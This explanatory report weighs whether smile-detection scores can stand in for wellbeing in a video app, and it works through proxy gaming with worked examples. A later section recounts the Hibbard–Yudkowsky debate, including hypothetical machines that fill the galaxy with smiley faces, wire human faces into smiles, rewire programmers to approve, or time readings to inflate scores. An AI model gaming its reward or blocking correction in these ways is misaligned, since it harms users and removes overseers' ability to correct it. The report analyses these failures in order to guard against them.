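Comparing each user only with themselves avoids much of the problem. An app that misses 15% of one person's smiles on every kind of video will still tend to rank that person's favourites correctly. The problem arises when an app applies one threshold to everyone or adds up smiles across people.

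### When a smile reading can be trusted

Emotion recognition software is good at distinguishing a clear smile from a neutral face. The Kokoro Sensor did this well and consistently, and FaceReader correctly classified every happy face in a standard set of posed pictures. Küster and colleagues cite early evidence that such programs' readings correlate highly with electrical activity in the facial muscles, which is a better check on movement than another person's opinion. Software also produces the same result every time for the same picture, and it can process more video than any team of human coders.

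A developer can make good use of emotion recognition software if users face the camera in decent light, the videos are meant to be funny, and the app compares each person's reactions with that person's usual ones. For some purposes, the reason for a smile may not matter. Küster and colleagues point out that a company trying to predict which product people will choose can use polite smiles, as long as the predictions are accurate. But in one advertising study they describe, people were less likely to want the product when they smiled very little or a great deal than when they smiled a moderate amount.

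Vendors make modest claims, at least in their technical documents. Noldus writes that FaceReader does not distinguish acted from felt expressions, and that it will label a face happy if people would take it to be happy. Hume AI's *Use case guidelines* repeat the company's warning against reading its labels as feelings. But in the same note, Noldus also writes that valence shows whether a person's "overall emotional state" is positive or negative. A customer who read only that sentence would expect much more than the program can deliver.

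Hume AI's *Expression Measurement API FAQ* advises developers to check early on whether its scores predict an outcome they already know is important, such as customer satisfaction. This is sound advice, but the check applies only to the version tested. The FAQ describes an API whose scores could fall outside the range from 0 to 1, and gives 14 June 2026 as the last day to use it. Other Hume AI documentation describes an API that returns probabilities for 48 facial expressions but, by default, only for the two largest faces in the picture. A developer who switched APIs would have to repeat the whole audit, because a score of 0.5 for amusement might not mean the same thing in both.

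## Comparing facial measures with wellbeing over days and years

A developer who follows Hume AI's advice to check face scores against an outcome that matters may have to wait for that outcome. Customers know at the end of a session whether they are satisfied, but life satisfaction, depression and the state of a marriage change over weeks or years. A face score could be accurate for every moment it covers and still be a poor guide to those slower changes.

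### What an accurate camera misses

In *Smartphone monitoring of smiling as a behavioral proxy of well-being*, Poh, Liao and colleagues (2025) used phones' front cameras to record 233 American adults for a week. The phones took eight-second clips during the first ten minutes after each unlock, as long as a face was in view. Each participant uploaded an average of 231 clips a day, or about 31 minutes of video. Participants slept 6.6 hours a night, so the clips covered about 3% of their waking time.

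That 3% left out any time the phone was in a pocket. The researchers, who work at Google, also told participants to delete clips that showed other people. This protected privacy but removed some of the occasions when people smile most.

Even so, average smile intensity (strictly, the software's confidence that a smile was present) was lowest on Mondays and highest on Sundays. Across the days of the week, it correlated at .92 with the happiness that Americans reported in a national poll. But that correlation is based on seven pairs of averages, so it doesn't show whether the people who smiled more were happier. Averaging over 233 people also hides most of the differences between them. In the statistical model, the standard deviation of people's usual smile levels was .87, about twelve times the difference between weekdays and weekends (.07).

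Suppose Maria smiles in 30% of her clips in an ordinary week and 20% in a bad one, while Tom smiles in 8% and 4%. A service that checked on anyone below 10% would contact Tom every week and never contact Maria. Comparing each person with their own average would fix this, but it would also remove any information about which of them is more satisfied with life.

Facial measures taken while someone uses an app can miss harm that comes later. Suppose an extra hour of videos raises a viewer's mood by one point on a ten-point scale during that hour, but the lost sleep lowers it by 0.2 points for the next 16 waking hours. The viewer gains one point-hour and loses 3.2. The camera records the whole gain but can record the loss only if the viewer opens the app the next day, when a system that detects the low mood might respond with more videos.

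### Smiles in yearbooks and profile photographs

*Expressions of Positive Emotion in Women's College Yearbook Pictures* (Harker and Keltner, 2001) provides the best-known evidence that a smile can predict later wellbeing. Harker and Keltner scored the yearbook portraits of 114 women who graduated from Mills College in California around 1960, adding how strongly each woman raised her lip corners to how strongly she raised her cheeks. Women with higher smile scores also scored higher on a wellbeing questionnaire at ages 21, 27, 43 and 52. They were more satisfied with their marriages at 52, but not at 43.

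The photographs were posed, and all but three of the women smiled, so the result depends on how strongly they smiled. The sample was also small. With 100 people, a correlation has to reach about .20 to be statistically significant, and only 49 women had data at age 21.

Freese, Meland and Irwin (2006), in *Expressions of positive emotion in photographs*, tried to repeat the finding with 3,007 people who had graduated from Wisconsin high schools in 1957. Four coders sorted the portraits into Duchenne smiles, other smiles and no smile. When the graduates were in their fifties, the groups differed by at most .086 standard deviations on psychological wellbeing and depressed feelings. The largest difference was in men's wellbeing. With a difference that size, a randomly chosen man with a Duchenne smile would have higher wellbeing than a randomly chosen other man about 52% of the time.

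There were a few exceptions. For example, 83% of the women with Duchenne smiles felt "very close" to their husbands at 53, compared with 77% of those with other smiles. But the few significant results mostly disappeared in the data from about age 65.

The Wisconsin study was not an exact replication. Its coders could not agree well enough on how strong each smile was, so it could have missed an effect that depends on strength. The Mills women were also older and attended an elite college. Freese and colleagues found a more basic problem when they looked at portraits of some of the same students from the year before. Among those who smiled both times, 15 of the 36 with a Duchenne smile in 1957 also had one in 1956, as did 11 of the 19 with another kind of smile in 1957. Whether a student smiled at all was more consistent. If Duchenne smiles are this inconsistent between portraits taken a year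 apart, a Duchenne smile in one portrait is unlikely to predict much about the next thirty years.

Later studies of photographs have given mixed results. *What A "Facebook Smile" Reveals About Future Happiness* reports that smile intensity in first-semester profile pictures predicted students' life satisfaction three and a half years later, even after controlling for personality and initial life satisfaction, which makes the design stronger than a simple correlation. However, the second of its studies had only 36 students, according to Pacific Standard's *Facebook Profile Pics Predict Future Happiness*. With that sample size, an observed correlation of .40 would be compatible with a true value anywhere from .08 to .64. Students also choose their profile pictures, so a picture may show how they want to appear to friends.

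Scientific American reports on a DePauw University study in which one in four of the people with the weakest smiles in their college photographs later divorced, compared with one in 20 of those with the widest smiles. Comparing the two extremes makes the link look stronger than it would across everyone in between.

Photographs can also mislead because customs change. An earlier study found that baseball players who smiled more in their photographs lived longer. *Does Smile Intensity in Photographs Really Predict Longevity?* tested this in a nearly identical sample of 224 players, a separate group of 527 and the full database of 13,530. According to The Psychologist, players born earlier were less likely to smile for the camera and had shorter lives. Once the researchers accounted for birth year, smiling no longer predicted survival.

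### Smiling and depression on phones

Researchers can use phones to record people repeatedly and ask about their symptoms each time. In *Identifying Vocal and Facial Biomarkers of Depression in Large-Scale Remote Recordings*, Hidalgo Julia, Lewis and colleagues (2025) followed 954 people with symptoms of depression in the BeWell trial. Six times over about four months, participants filled out the PHQ-8, an eight-question depression survey scored from 0 to 24, and talked to an app for 90 seconds about a recent emotional experience.

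People who smiled more tended to be less depressed, and people also tended to be less depressed when they smiled more than was usual for them. The second result is more useful for a product that tracks its users, because differences in expressiveness between people can't explain it.

The researchers then tried to predict individual scores, using recordings from 1,086 people. The table shows how each method did on data they had held back.

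| Information used | Average error, in points | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| The average score of the whole group | 3.79 | 0% |
| Face, voice and words, without a personal baseline | 3.63 | 7% |
| The person's own average PHQ-8 score | 2.47 | 49.2% |
| A personal baseline and the face | 2.45 | 52.5% |
| A personal baseline and the words | 2.44 | 53.4% |
| A personal baseline, face, voice and words | 2.43 | 53.8% |

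Most of the accuracy came from the person's earlier symptom reports. Adding facial measures reduced the average error by only 0.02 points on a 24-point scale. The gain in variation explained was larger, at about three percentage points, so facial measures may have contributed something, but they would rarely change conclusions about a user. For a new user whose symptoms the app had never asked about, predictions using all three sources were barely better than guessing the group average.

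A more controlled follow-up, *Designing an Affective Mobile Probe to Measure Smile Dynamics in Depression* (Hidalgo Julia, Lewis and colleagues, 2026), analyzed 2,702 observations of how 684 BeWell participants reacted, over 16 weeks, to short videos meant to make people smile. Stronger peak Duchenne smiles at videos that participants liked were associated with lower depression scores, again both between people and within the same person. This is consistent with depression blunting emotional reactions. But the study came from the same trial as the earlier one, so it is not independent confirmation. The test also depended on knowing which videos people liked. A feed that showed each user different videos and inferred what they liked from their smiles could not distinguish a depressed viewer from one who found the videos dull.

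*Do Depressive Facial Patterns Transfer Across Cultures and Contexts?* (2026) tested whether models of this kind work on new data by training them on one dataset and applying them to another. The datasets were a German trial with 256 participants and a collection of interviews with 275 people. In one direction, the models detected depression with an AUC of .70, but predictions of its severity transferred less well. An AUC of .70 corresponds roughly to a test that correctly classifies 65% of depressed people and 65% of everyone else. If 10% of an app's users were depressed, only about one in six of the people such a test flagged would be depressed.

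Smiling could be reliably linked to lower depression even if smiles don't mark pleasant moments. In *Smiling regulates emotion during traumatic recollection*, Ma, Zhou and colleagues (2026) analyzed more than a million transcribed sentences from people recounting traumatic experiences. People often smiled during intense negative feeling, and their sentences then became more positive. If smiling helps people get through a painful story, those who cope well may smile more for reasons largely unrelated to enjoyment.

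### Muscle activity and older faces

*Measuring Happiness and Psychological Wellbeing using EMG and FACS* (Achour-Benallegue, Costa-Garcia and Umemura, 2025) compared facial muscle activity directly with wellbeing questionnaires in only ten older people. Participants answered questions about happiness and then recalled the feelings behind their answers. In some tasks, they deliberately expressed those feelings as they recalled them. Participants with higher wellbeing scores had stronger activity in the muscle around the eye.

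This pilot's design is somewhat circular. People who gave happier answers then had happier feelings to recall, so their faces may have reflected the task rather than their lives. A product would have to rely on video, and FaceReader's analysis of video from the same sessions showed the opposite pattern for raised cheeks, the movement this muscle produces.

Age may also weaken the link between facial expression and feeling. Sato and Saito (2024), in *Weak subjective–facial coherence as a possible emotional coping in older adults*, found only three studies that had compared this link in older and younger adults. In one, the activity of frowning muscles tracked unpleasant feelings less closely in older people as they watched films. In another, which used food, the link was weaker in older people for a chewing muscle. The third found no age difference, but its participants rated how stirred up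 they felt rather than how pleasant or unpleasant the feeling was.

Sato and Saito suggest that a looser link might help older people cope, though they call this speculation. Whatever the explanation, a score validated on students may work less well for older people. Older people often report higher wellbeing than younger people, so a weak facial signal doesn't necessarily mean that anything is wrong.

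### Married couples in conversation

Fora, Miville and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing multidimensional facial synchrony for relationship quality detection*, looked for signs of a good marriage in how two partners' faces move together. Of about 150 couples filmed for an earlier project, only 27 had at least a minute of video in which the software could track both partners. The researchers measured 20 facial movements in each couple's first such minute, then divided the couples into two groups with a clustering program that wasn't given their ratings of their marriages.

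The groups scored .80 on a measure of how clearly separated they were, compared with .46 for a simpler method. But groups can be clearly separated without matching the quality of the marriages. StudyFinds' *AI Facial Tracking Could Help Spot Troubled Marriages, Study Finds* (2026) reports that the program put most of the lower-rated couples together but correctly grouped fewer than half of the 13 higher-rated ones. It was therefore right about at most 20 of the 27 couples, while calling every marriage lower-rated would have been right about 14. The researchers also chose the cutoff between higher and lower ratings partly from how the scores were distributed across the groups, which would tend to make the match look better.

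The measure mixes how expressive partners are with how closely their expressions coincide. For each movement, it multiplies the partners' intensities at every instant and adds up the results. If both partners smile at intensity 50 for half the time, independently of each other, the average product is 625. For a couple who always smile together, also for half the time but at intensity 20, it is only 200, even though their smiles are more synchronized.

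*The dance of smiles* (2024) is better evidence that synchrony matters. Across four six-minute conversations, it found more synchronized smiling in 30 couples who were not distressed than in 31 who were seeking treatment. This is a difference between group averages. Measuring synchrony also requires both partners' faces, so a phone that films one person watching videos can't do it.

### Which studies used spontaneous faces and predicted individuals

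| Study | People | Were the faces spontaneous? | What the result describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harker and Keltner | 114 | No, posed portraits | Correlations across individuals |
| Freese and colleagues | 3,007 | No, posed portraits | Differences between groups |
| *What A "Facebook Smile" Reveals About Future Happiness* | 36 in the second study | No, profile pictures | Associations across individuals |
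| Poh and colleagues | 233 | Yes, during phone use | Averages by day and hour |
| Hidalgo Julia and colleagues, 2025 | 1,086 | Yes, while talking | Predictions for individuals |
| Hidalgo Julia and colleagues, 2026 | 684 | Yes, while watching videos | Associations between and within individuals |
| *Do Depressive Facial Patterns Transfer Across Cultures and Contexts?* | 256 and 275 | Yes, in the interviews | Predictions for individuals in new data |
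| Achour-Benallegue and colleagues | 10 | Only in part | Differences between groups |
| *The dance of smiles* | 61 couples | Yes, in a laboratory | Differences between groups |
| Fora and colleagues | 27 couples | Yes, in a laboratory | A grouping of the same 27 couples |

The two studies that made predictions about individuals from their spontaneous facial expressions and checked those predictions on other data were both about depression. Neither tested whether a face score predicts life satisfaction or a sense of purpose.

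### A validation study for a face score

The developer of a video app could test its face score as follows.

1. Participants fill out a survey covering life satisfaction, recent feelings and whether they find what they do worthwhile.
2. For four weeks, their phones ask at five random times a day how pleasant or unpleasant they feel, including when the app is closed. The software scores their faces whenever the app is open.
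3. The researchers calculate each person's average face score and how far each reading departs from it.
4. Three months later, participants take the wellbeing survey again.
5. The researchers predict the later survey from the first survey and the momentary reports. They then add the face scores and see whether the predictions improve for people whose data they didn't use to build the model.

The third step separates two questions that a single correlation would mix. In simplified form, the BeWell researchers' model is:

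wellbeing at time t = a + B × (the person's average face score) + W × (the departure from that average at time t)

The between-person association (B) shows whether people who smile more are better off than others, which is what a service needs if it ranks users by who most needs help. A system that follows one user's mood relies instead on the within-person association (W), which shows whether a person is better off when they smile more than usual. The two can differ in size or even have opposite signs, so a good result for one doesn't validate the other.

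The last step is the hardest to pass, because a face score might correlate with later wellbeing and still add no information beyond the answer to a question that takes five seconds. Researchers should also decide in advance how to combine the frames into a daily score.

### How many people the study needs

To have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation r at the usual 5% significance level, a study needs about

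n = ((1.96 + 0.84) ÷ z)² + 3, where z = ½ ln((1 + r) ÷ (1 − r))

For r = .30, z is .3095 and n is 85. That is enough people to detect the correlation, but too few to measure it precisely. If 85 people produced an observed correlation of .30, the 95% confidence interval would run from about .09 to .48. At the bottom of that range, the score would be nearly useless. To estimate the correlation to within .10 either way, the study needs about (1.96 × (1 − r²) ÷ 0.10)² people, or roughly 320.

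These figures count people who finish the study. If 30% drop out before the final survey, the developer has to recruit about 122 people for the smaller study and 458 for the larger one. Taking more readings from each person doesn't make up for having too few people. Separate estimates for older and younger users, each as precise as the larger study's, would take about 320 people in each group.

Testing whether facial measures improve predictions of later wellbeing based on surveys and momentary reports can take even more people. If the surveys and reports explain 25% of the variation in later wellbeing and adding facial measures explains one percentage point more, a study needs about 580 people to detect that gain.

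A correlation of .30 would also be a modest success. At that level, someone who smiles more than average has about a 60% chance of being above average in wellbeing, if both measures follow a normal distribution.

### The case against relying on self-report

The procedure treats people's answers as the standard, but those answers have weaknesses too. Poh and colleagues point out that people misremember how they felt, give answers that make them look good and tire of repeated surveys. Being asked may also change the answer. The participants in Poh and colleagues' study didn't know anyone would analyze their smiles, so they had no reason to adjust them.

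In *Facial Expressions and Self-Reported Emotions When Viewing Nature Images*, Franěk, Petružálek and Šefara (2022) showed 51 Czech students pictures of dramatic mountains and coasts and of ordinary countryside. Facial software found no difference in emotion between the two kinds of scene, but when the students saw the pictures again and rated their feelings, they reported more positive feelings about the mountains and coasts. The researchers suspect that the students were repeating common ideas about beautiful landscapes. If so, the facial measure was more accurate than the ratings. But the students' faces showed little emotion throughout, so they may have enjoyed the dramatic scenes more without showing it. The study can't distinguish between these explanations.

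Random error in self-reports is too small to explain why a face score correlates weakly with them. If a questionnaire's reliability is .80, meaning that 80% of the variation in its scores reflects real differences, an observed correlation of .30 would rise to .34 with a perfectly reliable questionnaire. Even if the reliability were only .50, the correlation would rise only to .42.

A consistent bias is more serious. People who want social approval may report more happiness than they feel, but the same bias can affect their facial expressions. In Harker and Keltner's study, women with stronger yearbook smiles also scored higher on a measure of wanting social approval (a correlation of .20), and controlling for that measure substantially affected the link between smiles and wellbeing at ages 21 and 43.

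Rejecting self-report altogether would also remove most of the evidence for face scores, since nearly all the studies of depression, marriage and life satisfaction checked face scores against people's own answers. It would be better to add outcomes that don't come from the participant. In Harker and Keltner's study, for example, psychologists who spent a day with about fifty of the women rated those with stronger yearbook smiles as warmer and less prone to negative emotion. If a face score predicted friends' ratings or days off sick better than self-reports did, a developer would have a reason to trust the face score when the two disagreed.

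The most practical objection to frequent questions is that few people will answer five a day for years. Researchers could use the validation data to test whether a face score combined with one question a week predicts later wellbeing as well as one question a day. If it does, each user would have six fewer questions to answer each week.

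## Checking what happens when a system is trained to produce smiles

The validation study measures how closely face scores follow wellbeing while nobody is using the scores to choose what people see. A score could pass that test and still fail once a developer trains a system to raise it, because training will favour anything that makes people smile, including things that do them no good. Researchers have trained several systems on people's faces, mostly in small experiments. They usually measured whether the system got better at its task, not whether the people watching it were better off.

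### Drawings trained on viewers' smiles

In *Learning via social awareness* (Jaques, McCleary and colleagues, 2018), researchers at MIT and Google tried to improve Sketch RNN, a program that draws cats, crabs, rhinoceroses and other things stroke by stroke. The program makes each drawing from a list of 128 numbers, so the researchers could search for numbers that produced drawings people smiled at.

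The researchers first had to decide which expressions to reward. In a pilot with seven users and 30 sketches, users gave higher ratings when software detected more contentment (a correlation of .58) or amusement (.55) in their faces, and lower ratings when it detected more concentration (−.58) or sadness (−.41).

Next, 28 users looked at 334 sketches while their webcams recorded their reactions. The researchers compared each reaction with that user's average expression. They trained one neural network to predict the reaction from the 128 numbers and another to adjust the numbers so that the predicted reaction improved. The training used only 63 to 69 sketches of each kind of object.

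New users then saw drawings from the original and trained programs in random order, without knowing which was which. Across 76 users and 536 sketches, the trained program's drawings produced more amusement and less sadness. Contentment and concentration also moved in the intended direction, but by amounts that could be due to chance. In a separate test, 79 users chose between pairs of sketches and preferred the trained program's drawing 62% of the time (2,843 choices to 1,770).

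The users' preferences are a stronger result than the changes in their expressions. The changes in amusement and sadness only just reached statistical significance, and neither would have remained significant after correcting for the four expressions tested. The training also didn't use the 79 users' choices, so those choices are a fair check on whether the program had learned to make drawings people like or only drawings they smile at.

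Some of the smiles had nothing to do with the quality of the drawings. Users smiled at the idea of an AI making drawings and at their own faces in the webcam picture. One user smiled broadly at a drawing that Jaques and colleagues describe as no better than a scribble. The software may have read all these smiles correctly, but a program that learned from them would have wrongly counted them as signs of good drawings.

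The software also detected more sadness (a correlation of .25) and less concentration (−.16) the more sketches a user had already seen. The training penalized sadness, so the same drawing would tend to do worse on that measure late in a session than early. Showing drawings in random order spreads this error evenly. A feed that always shows its top-ranked videos first would keep inflating their scores, because viewers would see them before their expressions drifted.

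The trained program drew cats with larger, smiling faces and whiskers. These may be better drawings of cats, or people may smile back at a smiling cat. The difference hardly matters for a drawing program that the researchers trained once on a fixed set of reactions. But an app like BlitzMe collects new smiles every day and uses them to pick the next videos, so it has many more chances to find videos that make people smile for the wrong reason.

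### Teaching a task with facial expressions

Other researchers have used faces to teach a system a task. In *Face valuing* (Veeriah, Pilarski and Sutton, 2016), a simulated hand had to choose the grip its user wanted for each object, a problem taken from prosthetic arms. The user pressed a button when the hand did something wrong, and the program learned which facial positions tended to come before a button press. When every object was new, the user pressed the button an average of 137 times, against 624 with a version that had no facial data. The version with facial data had learned to try one grip after another until the user made a "go ahead" face.

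That result comes from a single trained user, whom the researchers had asked to be as expressive as possible and to use simple, repeatable expressions, so the face served as a deliberate signal, like a second button. The comparison also put the version without the camera at a disadvantage, because its only information about each new object was an unfamiliar identification number. When there were only two grips to choose from, the version without the camera did better.

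*Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues, 2020) tested far more people. At a science museum in Amsterdam, 561 visitors taught a program to play a version of Super Mario by pressing one key to reward it and another to punish it. The researchers told some visitors that the program would also learn from their facial expressions, although it learned only from the keys. Some visitors also saw how their program ranked against those of family or friends in the same room.

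Afterwards, a neural network predicted which key a visitor had pressed from the two seconds of video around the press. Its accuracy was 66% for visitors who had neither the instruction about faces nor the rankings, 70% with only the instruction, 73% with only the rankings, and 78% with both. Random guessing was right about 50% of the time.

Visitors who thought their expressions counted moved their mouths more, which Li and colleagues attribute to exaggeration. This made the faces easier to read, but a product that tells users it learns from their smiles may therefore get different smiles from those in its validation study. If it doesn't tell them, it is using their faces without their knowledge.

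The researchers then replayed the sessions with the network's guesses in place of the key presses. In the group with 78% accuracy, the program reached a game score of about 10, compared with about 20 when every guess was right. In the other three groups, it did only a little better than with random feedback. Nobody in the study taught the program live with facial expressions alone.

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, did test live learning. They first had 17 participants watch a simulated taxi, and paid them according to its earnings so that they would care how it did. The taxi gained 6 for picking up a passenger, lost 1 for hitting a roadblock, and lost 5 for hitting a parked car. The researchers told participants that their reactions were being recorded for research, but not how the recordings would be used. A neural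 network learned to infer from the participants' faces and head movements which of these events had just happened.

Ten new observers each took part in one session, and in nine of the ten sessions a taxi guided by the observer's reactions did better than one driven at random. Beating random driving is a low bar, but the signal was faint. When six of the researchers tried to rank the three events by watching the first observers' faces, only one did significantly better than chance. The network also worked on a second task, in which a robot sorted cans for recycling. When the researchers pooled the observers' reactions, the network's ranking of eight attempts correlated at .70 with the correct ranking.

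The taxi used faces as evidence of which events paid, then drove to earn the most. If an observer had grinned at a message on their phone, the taxi might have drawn a wrong conclusion about roadblocks. Sending more such messages would not have increased its reward, as it would for a feed rewarded for smiles. Other researchers have built the expression into the reward. Li and colleagues describe a robot tutor by Gordon and colleagues that worked with 34 preschool children for two months and was rewarded for pleasant, engaged faces. Cui and colleagues cite a 2019 system by Zadok and colleagues that steered an agent toward behaviour likely to make people smile.

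More recent evidence is less encouraging, even for using faces as a source of information. In the 2025 study where people discussed recipes with an error-prone robot, no model could detect from participants' faces when they had noticed a mistake. The participants were busy talking and had no money at stake, so their situation was closer to how most people use a product than being paid to watch a taxi.

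### Choosing the highest score from many

A proxy can lose much of its value even if the system does nothing except choose between existing videos. Suppose each video has a face score x and a feeling y, which is how much the viewer enjoys it. Both are in standard deviations from the average and follow a normal distribution. If they correlate at .30, about the average in research on emotion and expression, then

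y = 0.30x + e

where e is the part of the feeling that the score doesn't reflect. It averages zero whatever the score is.

The feed now shows the video with the highest score out of 100. The largest of 100 random draws from a normal distribution is, on average, 2.51 standard deviations above the mean. The feed chose the video using only x, so e still averages zero, and the expected feeling is 0.30 × 2.51 = 0.75. The video's score is exceptional, but the viewer is expected to enjoy it only moderately more than an average video, and there is about a one in five chance that they will enjoy it less.

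A larger selection widens the gap:

| Videos to choose from | Average score of the top video | Average feeling |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.46 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.75 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 1.16 |

This is a reason not to take the score at face value, but the score is still usable because the viewer gains from each increase. An app that compares one person's reactions to funny videos can also do better. With a correlation of .65, which is typical for amusement within one person, the video that drew the biggest smile out of 100 would be 1.63 standard deviations above that person's average in feeling.

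The calculation assumes the relationship is the same at the extremes as in the middle, which may be too generous. In the advertising study Küster and colleagues described, people who smiled a great deal wanted the product less than those who smiled moderately.

### Raising the score through other causes of smiling

Wellbeing can actually fall if the things that produce smiles have a cost. Suppose a developer can put effort into two kinds of change. Effort a improves users' wellbeing directly, perhaps by helping them arrange to meet friends. Effort b produces smiles in other ways, perhaps with a stream of very short, very funny clips late at night. Each unit of b costs half a unit of wellbeing, in this case through lost sleep:

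wellbeing = a − 0.5b

The face score reflects wellbeing weakly and the other causes of smiling strongly:

score = 0.3 × wellbeing + 0.9b = 0.3a − 0.15b + 0.9b = 0.3a + 0.75b

The developer has one unit of effort to spend, defined by a² + b² = 1. The score rises fastest when a and b are in the same proportion as their effects on it, 0.3 to 0.75. Dividing both by √(0.3² + 0.75²) = 0.808 gives a = 0.371 and b = 0.928. The results are:

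- change in score = 0.3 × 0.371 + 0.75 × 0.928 = 0.81
- change in wellbeing = 0.371 − 0.5 × 0.928 = −0.09

If the developer had put all the effort into *a*, wellbeing would have risen by 1 but the score by only 0.30. Training on the score would instead select the plan that makes users slightly worse off.

Whether the highest-scoring plan raises or lowers wellbeing depends on how much harm the other smiles do. If each unit of b lowered wellbeing by less than about 0.38 units, the plan would still do some good. If b did no harm, the plan would raise wellbeing by 0.32. This may be why the sketches improved, since a drawing can't keep anyone up late and there are few ways to draw a crab that make people smile but leave them worse off.

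A validation study might not reveal the problem. Suppose that before any training, a and b vary independently across users, and a varies 1.7 times as much as b. The score and wellbeing then correlate at .31, so the score would look like a modest success. This correlation exists because people's lives differ mostly in a, but the training mostly changes b, which is the easier way to raise the score. The same could happen with a chatbot rewarded for the emotion in its user's messages.

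### Hibbard's proposal and the molecular smiley faces

Jaques and colleagues suggest that an AI motivated by people's expressed satisfaction would be less likely to act against human interests. In *Super-intelligent Machines* (2001), the computer scientist Bill Hibbard had made a similar proposal for machines much more intelligent than people. Simple machines would first learn to recognize happiness and unhappiness in faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then build what these machines had learned into more intelligent machines as basic values, so that human happiness reinforced the behavior that produced it.

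Hibbard preferred this to fixed laws, because laws are ambiguous and a superintelligent machine could search them for loopholes. He also thought it dangerous to reduce the machine's values to one number, since a machine that maximized average happiness might score higher if unhappy people died. He wanted the machine to care about people as a mother cares about her children, valuing each one and concentrating on whoever needs help.

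Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher, objected that such a machine might fill the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces. His argument in *Magical Categories* is about what a machine can learn from examples. Suppose programmers label some pictures of smiles as positive and pictures of frowns, cats, boats and cars as negative. The rule "a smiling human" fits all the labels, but so does a looser rule that also admits a smiley face made of molecules. The programmers can't tell from these examples which rule the machine has learned, because none of them is a molecular smiley face.

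While the machine is weak, it can get smiles only by pleasing people, so both rules lead to the same behaviour. Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015) includes a version of the story in which this early success seems to confirm that the method works. In an email to Hibbard (2006), Yudkowsky wrote that once the machine could make molecular faces, it would be too late to correct it, because the artificial smiles would vastly outnumber people's frowns.

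Hibbard replied in the same exchange, *Re: Two draft papers* (2006), that by the time anyone could build a superintelligence, it would recognize human expressions better than a person does. In *Reply to AIRisk* (2006), he called the scenario contradictory because the machine would be intelligent enough to control the galaxy but unable to tell a smiley face from a human face.

Yudkowsky responded that a program can distinguish two things without sorting them as the programmer would wish. In 2005, for example, software rated the Mona Lisa 83% happy. A better program could easily tell that the picture is a painting, but that wouldn't settle whether a painted smile should count. It should count if the purpose is to sort artworks, but not if it is to measure happiness.

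Hibbard gave a better reply in a later email (2006). He argued that people agree almost unanimously that a molecular smiley face is not a human being, so a machine rewarded for agreeing with people would learn to classify it as they do. He had also given up the idea of deciding in advance what the machine would recognize as a happy human. In his 2004 design, one learning process keeps updating that definition, reinforced by people's agreement, and another learns how to make people happy. This would let people correct the machine when something new came up. But it would also reward the machine for getting agreement, and Yudkowsky pointed out that the machine could manufacture tiny speakers that chirp "Yes! Good job!"

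How dangerous misclassified smiles are depends on whether people can correct the errors in time. If a video app starts counting cartoon faces on users' T-shirts as smiles, its developer can normally look at the highest-scoring frames, label the mistakes and retrain the detector. Hibbard and Yudkowsky were arguing about a machine that might prevent people from making such corrections.

### Real smiles that do not serve the person

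Yudkowsky also considered a machine whose concept of a smile matched Hibbard's in every case. He thought it would wire people's faces into permanent smiles and then start making copies. These would be real human faces with raised lip corners, so the detector would be right to classify them as smiles.

A developer needs to distinguish this problem from misclassification because the remedies differ. More varied training pictures can stop an app from counting a cartoon as a smile, but they can't help when a real smile has the wrong cause or when producing it does the user too much harm. The users who smiled at their own webcam pictures are a harmless case. The viewer who laughs at clips until two in the morning is a worse one, and a more accurate detector would reward the app more consistently for keeping them awake.

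Hibbard later accepted a form of this criticism. In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* (2012), he wrote that the machine would modify people to make them easier to satisfy. He thought this admission made the argument about smiley faces moot. By 2008 he had made "long-term life satisfaction" the goal, which is a much better measure of wellbeing than a smile. So improving the measure is not enough if the system can also change the people it measures. A feed might do this on a small scale by gradually training a user to prefer pranks to documentaries, because the user smiles every twenty seconds when watching pranks.

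A system might also raise its score without making anyone smile more. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2013) compares this to an experiment in which rats pressed a bar to stimulate the reward centres of their own brains. An app that could choose when to use the camera might learn to take readings just after punchlines, which would raise the average score without changing the user's evening.

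Richard Loosemore defends Hibbard in *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*. He thinks designers could make a machine check its plans with its programmers, who would reject the smiley faces. Yudkowsky had considered such a check, but feared that the machine might rewire the programmers' brains so that they approved. Loosemore asks why the machine would do this without first asking their permission. He thinks the disaster happens only because Yudkowsky assumes a machine that puts efficiency above everything else, which nobody has to build.

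Loosemore is right that this depends on the design. A feed that must stop when people say no might ask before switching a user to shorter videos and respect the answer, whereas a feed rewarded when people say yes might learn to ask at midnight, when the user is too tired to argue. The check therefore protects people only if somebody keeps it separate from the quantity that the system maximizes.

### Safeguards for a product that reads faces

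The most cautious use of a face score is as a warning sign. If someone who normally smiles in 30% of clips smiles in only 10% for a week, the app could ask how they are, then base its next step on their answer rather than the score. The absence of a warning would be weak evidence that someone is well, because emotion recognition software often mistakes unhappy faces for neutral ones. The developer also shouldn't reward the system for reducing warnings, since the easiest way to do that is to produce smiles.

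A developer who wants to learn from smiles can treat them as evidence of what users want, as Cui and colleagues did with the taxi. The simulated hand is another useful model, since its program used button presses to learn what the user's face meant. In a video app, users' stated preferences could serve the same purpose as the button presses. If a user asks for fewer pranks, the app should show fewer, however much the user smiles at them. Relying on stated preferences also gives some protection against what Cui and colleagues call adversarial reactions, in which people who know that a system is watching change their expressions to manipulate it.

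Any system trained on a face score also needs a measure of wellbeing that the training never uses. The developer could survey a random sample of users, while the app is closed, about their mood, sleep and satisfaction with life. Even if the answers stay out of the training data, the survey becomes a proxy too if the developer builds 100 versions of the feed and keeps the one with the best survey results. That version's result will also be partly luck, so the developer should test it on a new sample of users.

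The test should assign users at random to a feed trained on smiles or to one that ignores them, and it has to be large. Suppose that the training raises the face score by 0.81 standard deviations and lowers wellbeing by 0.09, like the changes in the worked example. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations at the usual 5% level, each group needs about

n = 2 × ((1.96 + 0.84) ÷ d)²

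By this calculation, a test needs 24 people per group to detect the rise in the score and about 1,900 per group to detect the fall in wellbeing. A developer who tested 100 people in each group would almost certainly see the extra smiles but would have only about a 10% chance of detecting the harm.

The developer should therefore decide before the test how large a fall in wellbeing would be unacceptable, and recruit enough people to detect it. A small test that finds no fall does not justify a launch. The developer should also continue the surveys after launch, because the feed will keep learning and users will get used to the camera. If the face score keeps rising while the survey results stay flat or fall, the developer should stop training on smiles.

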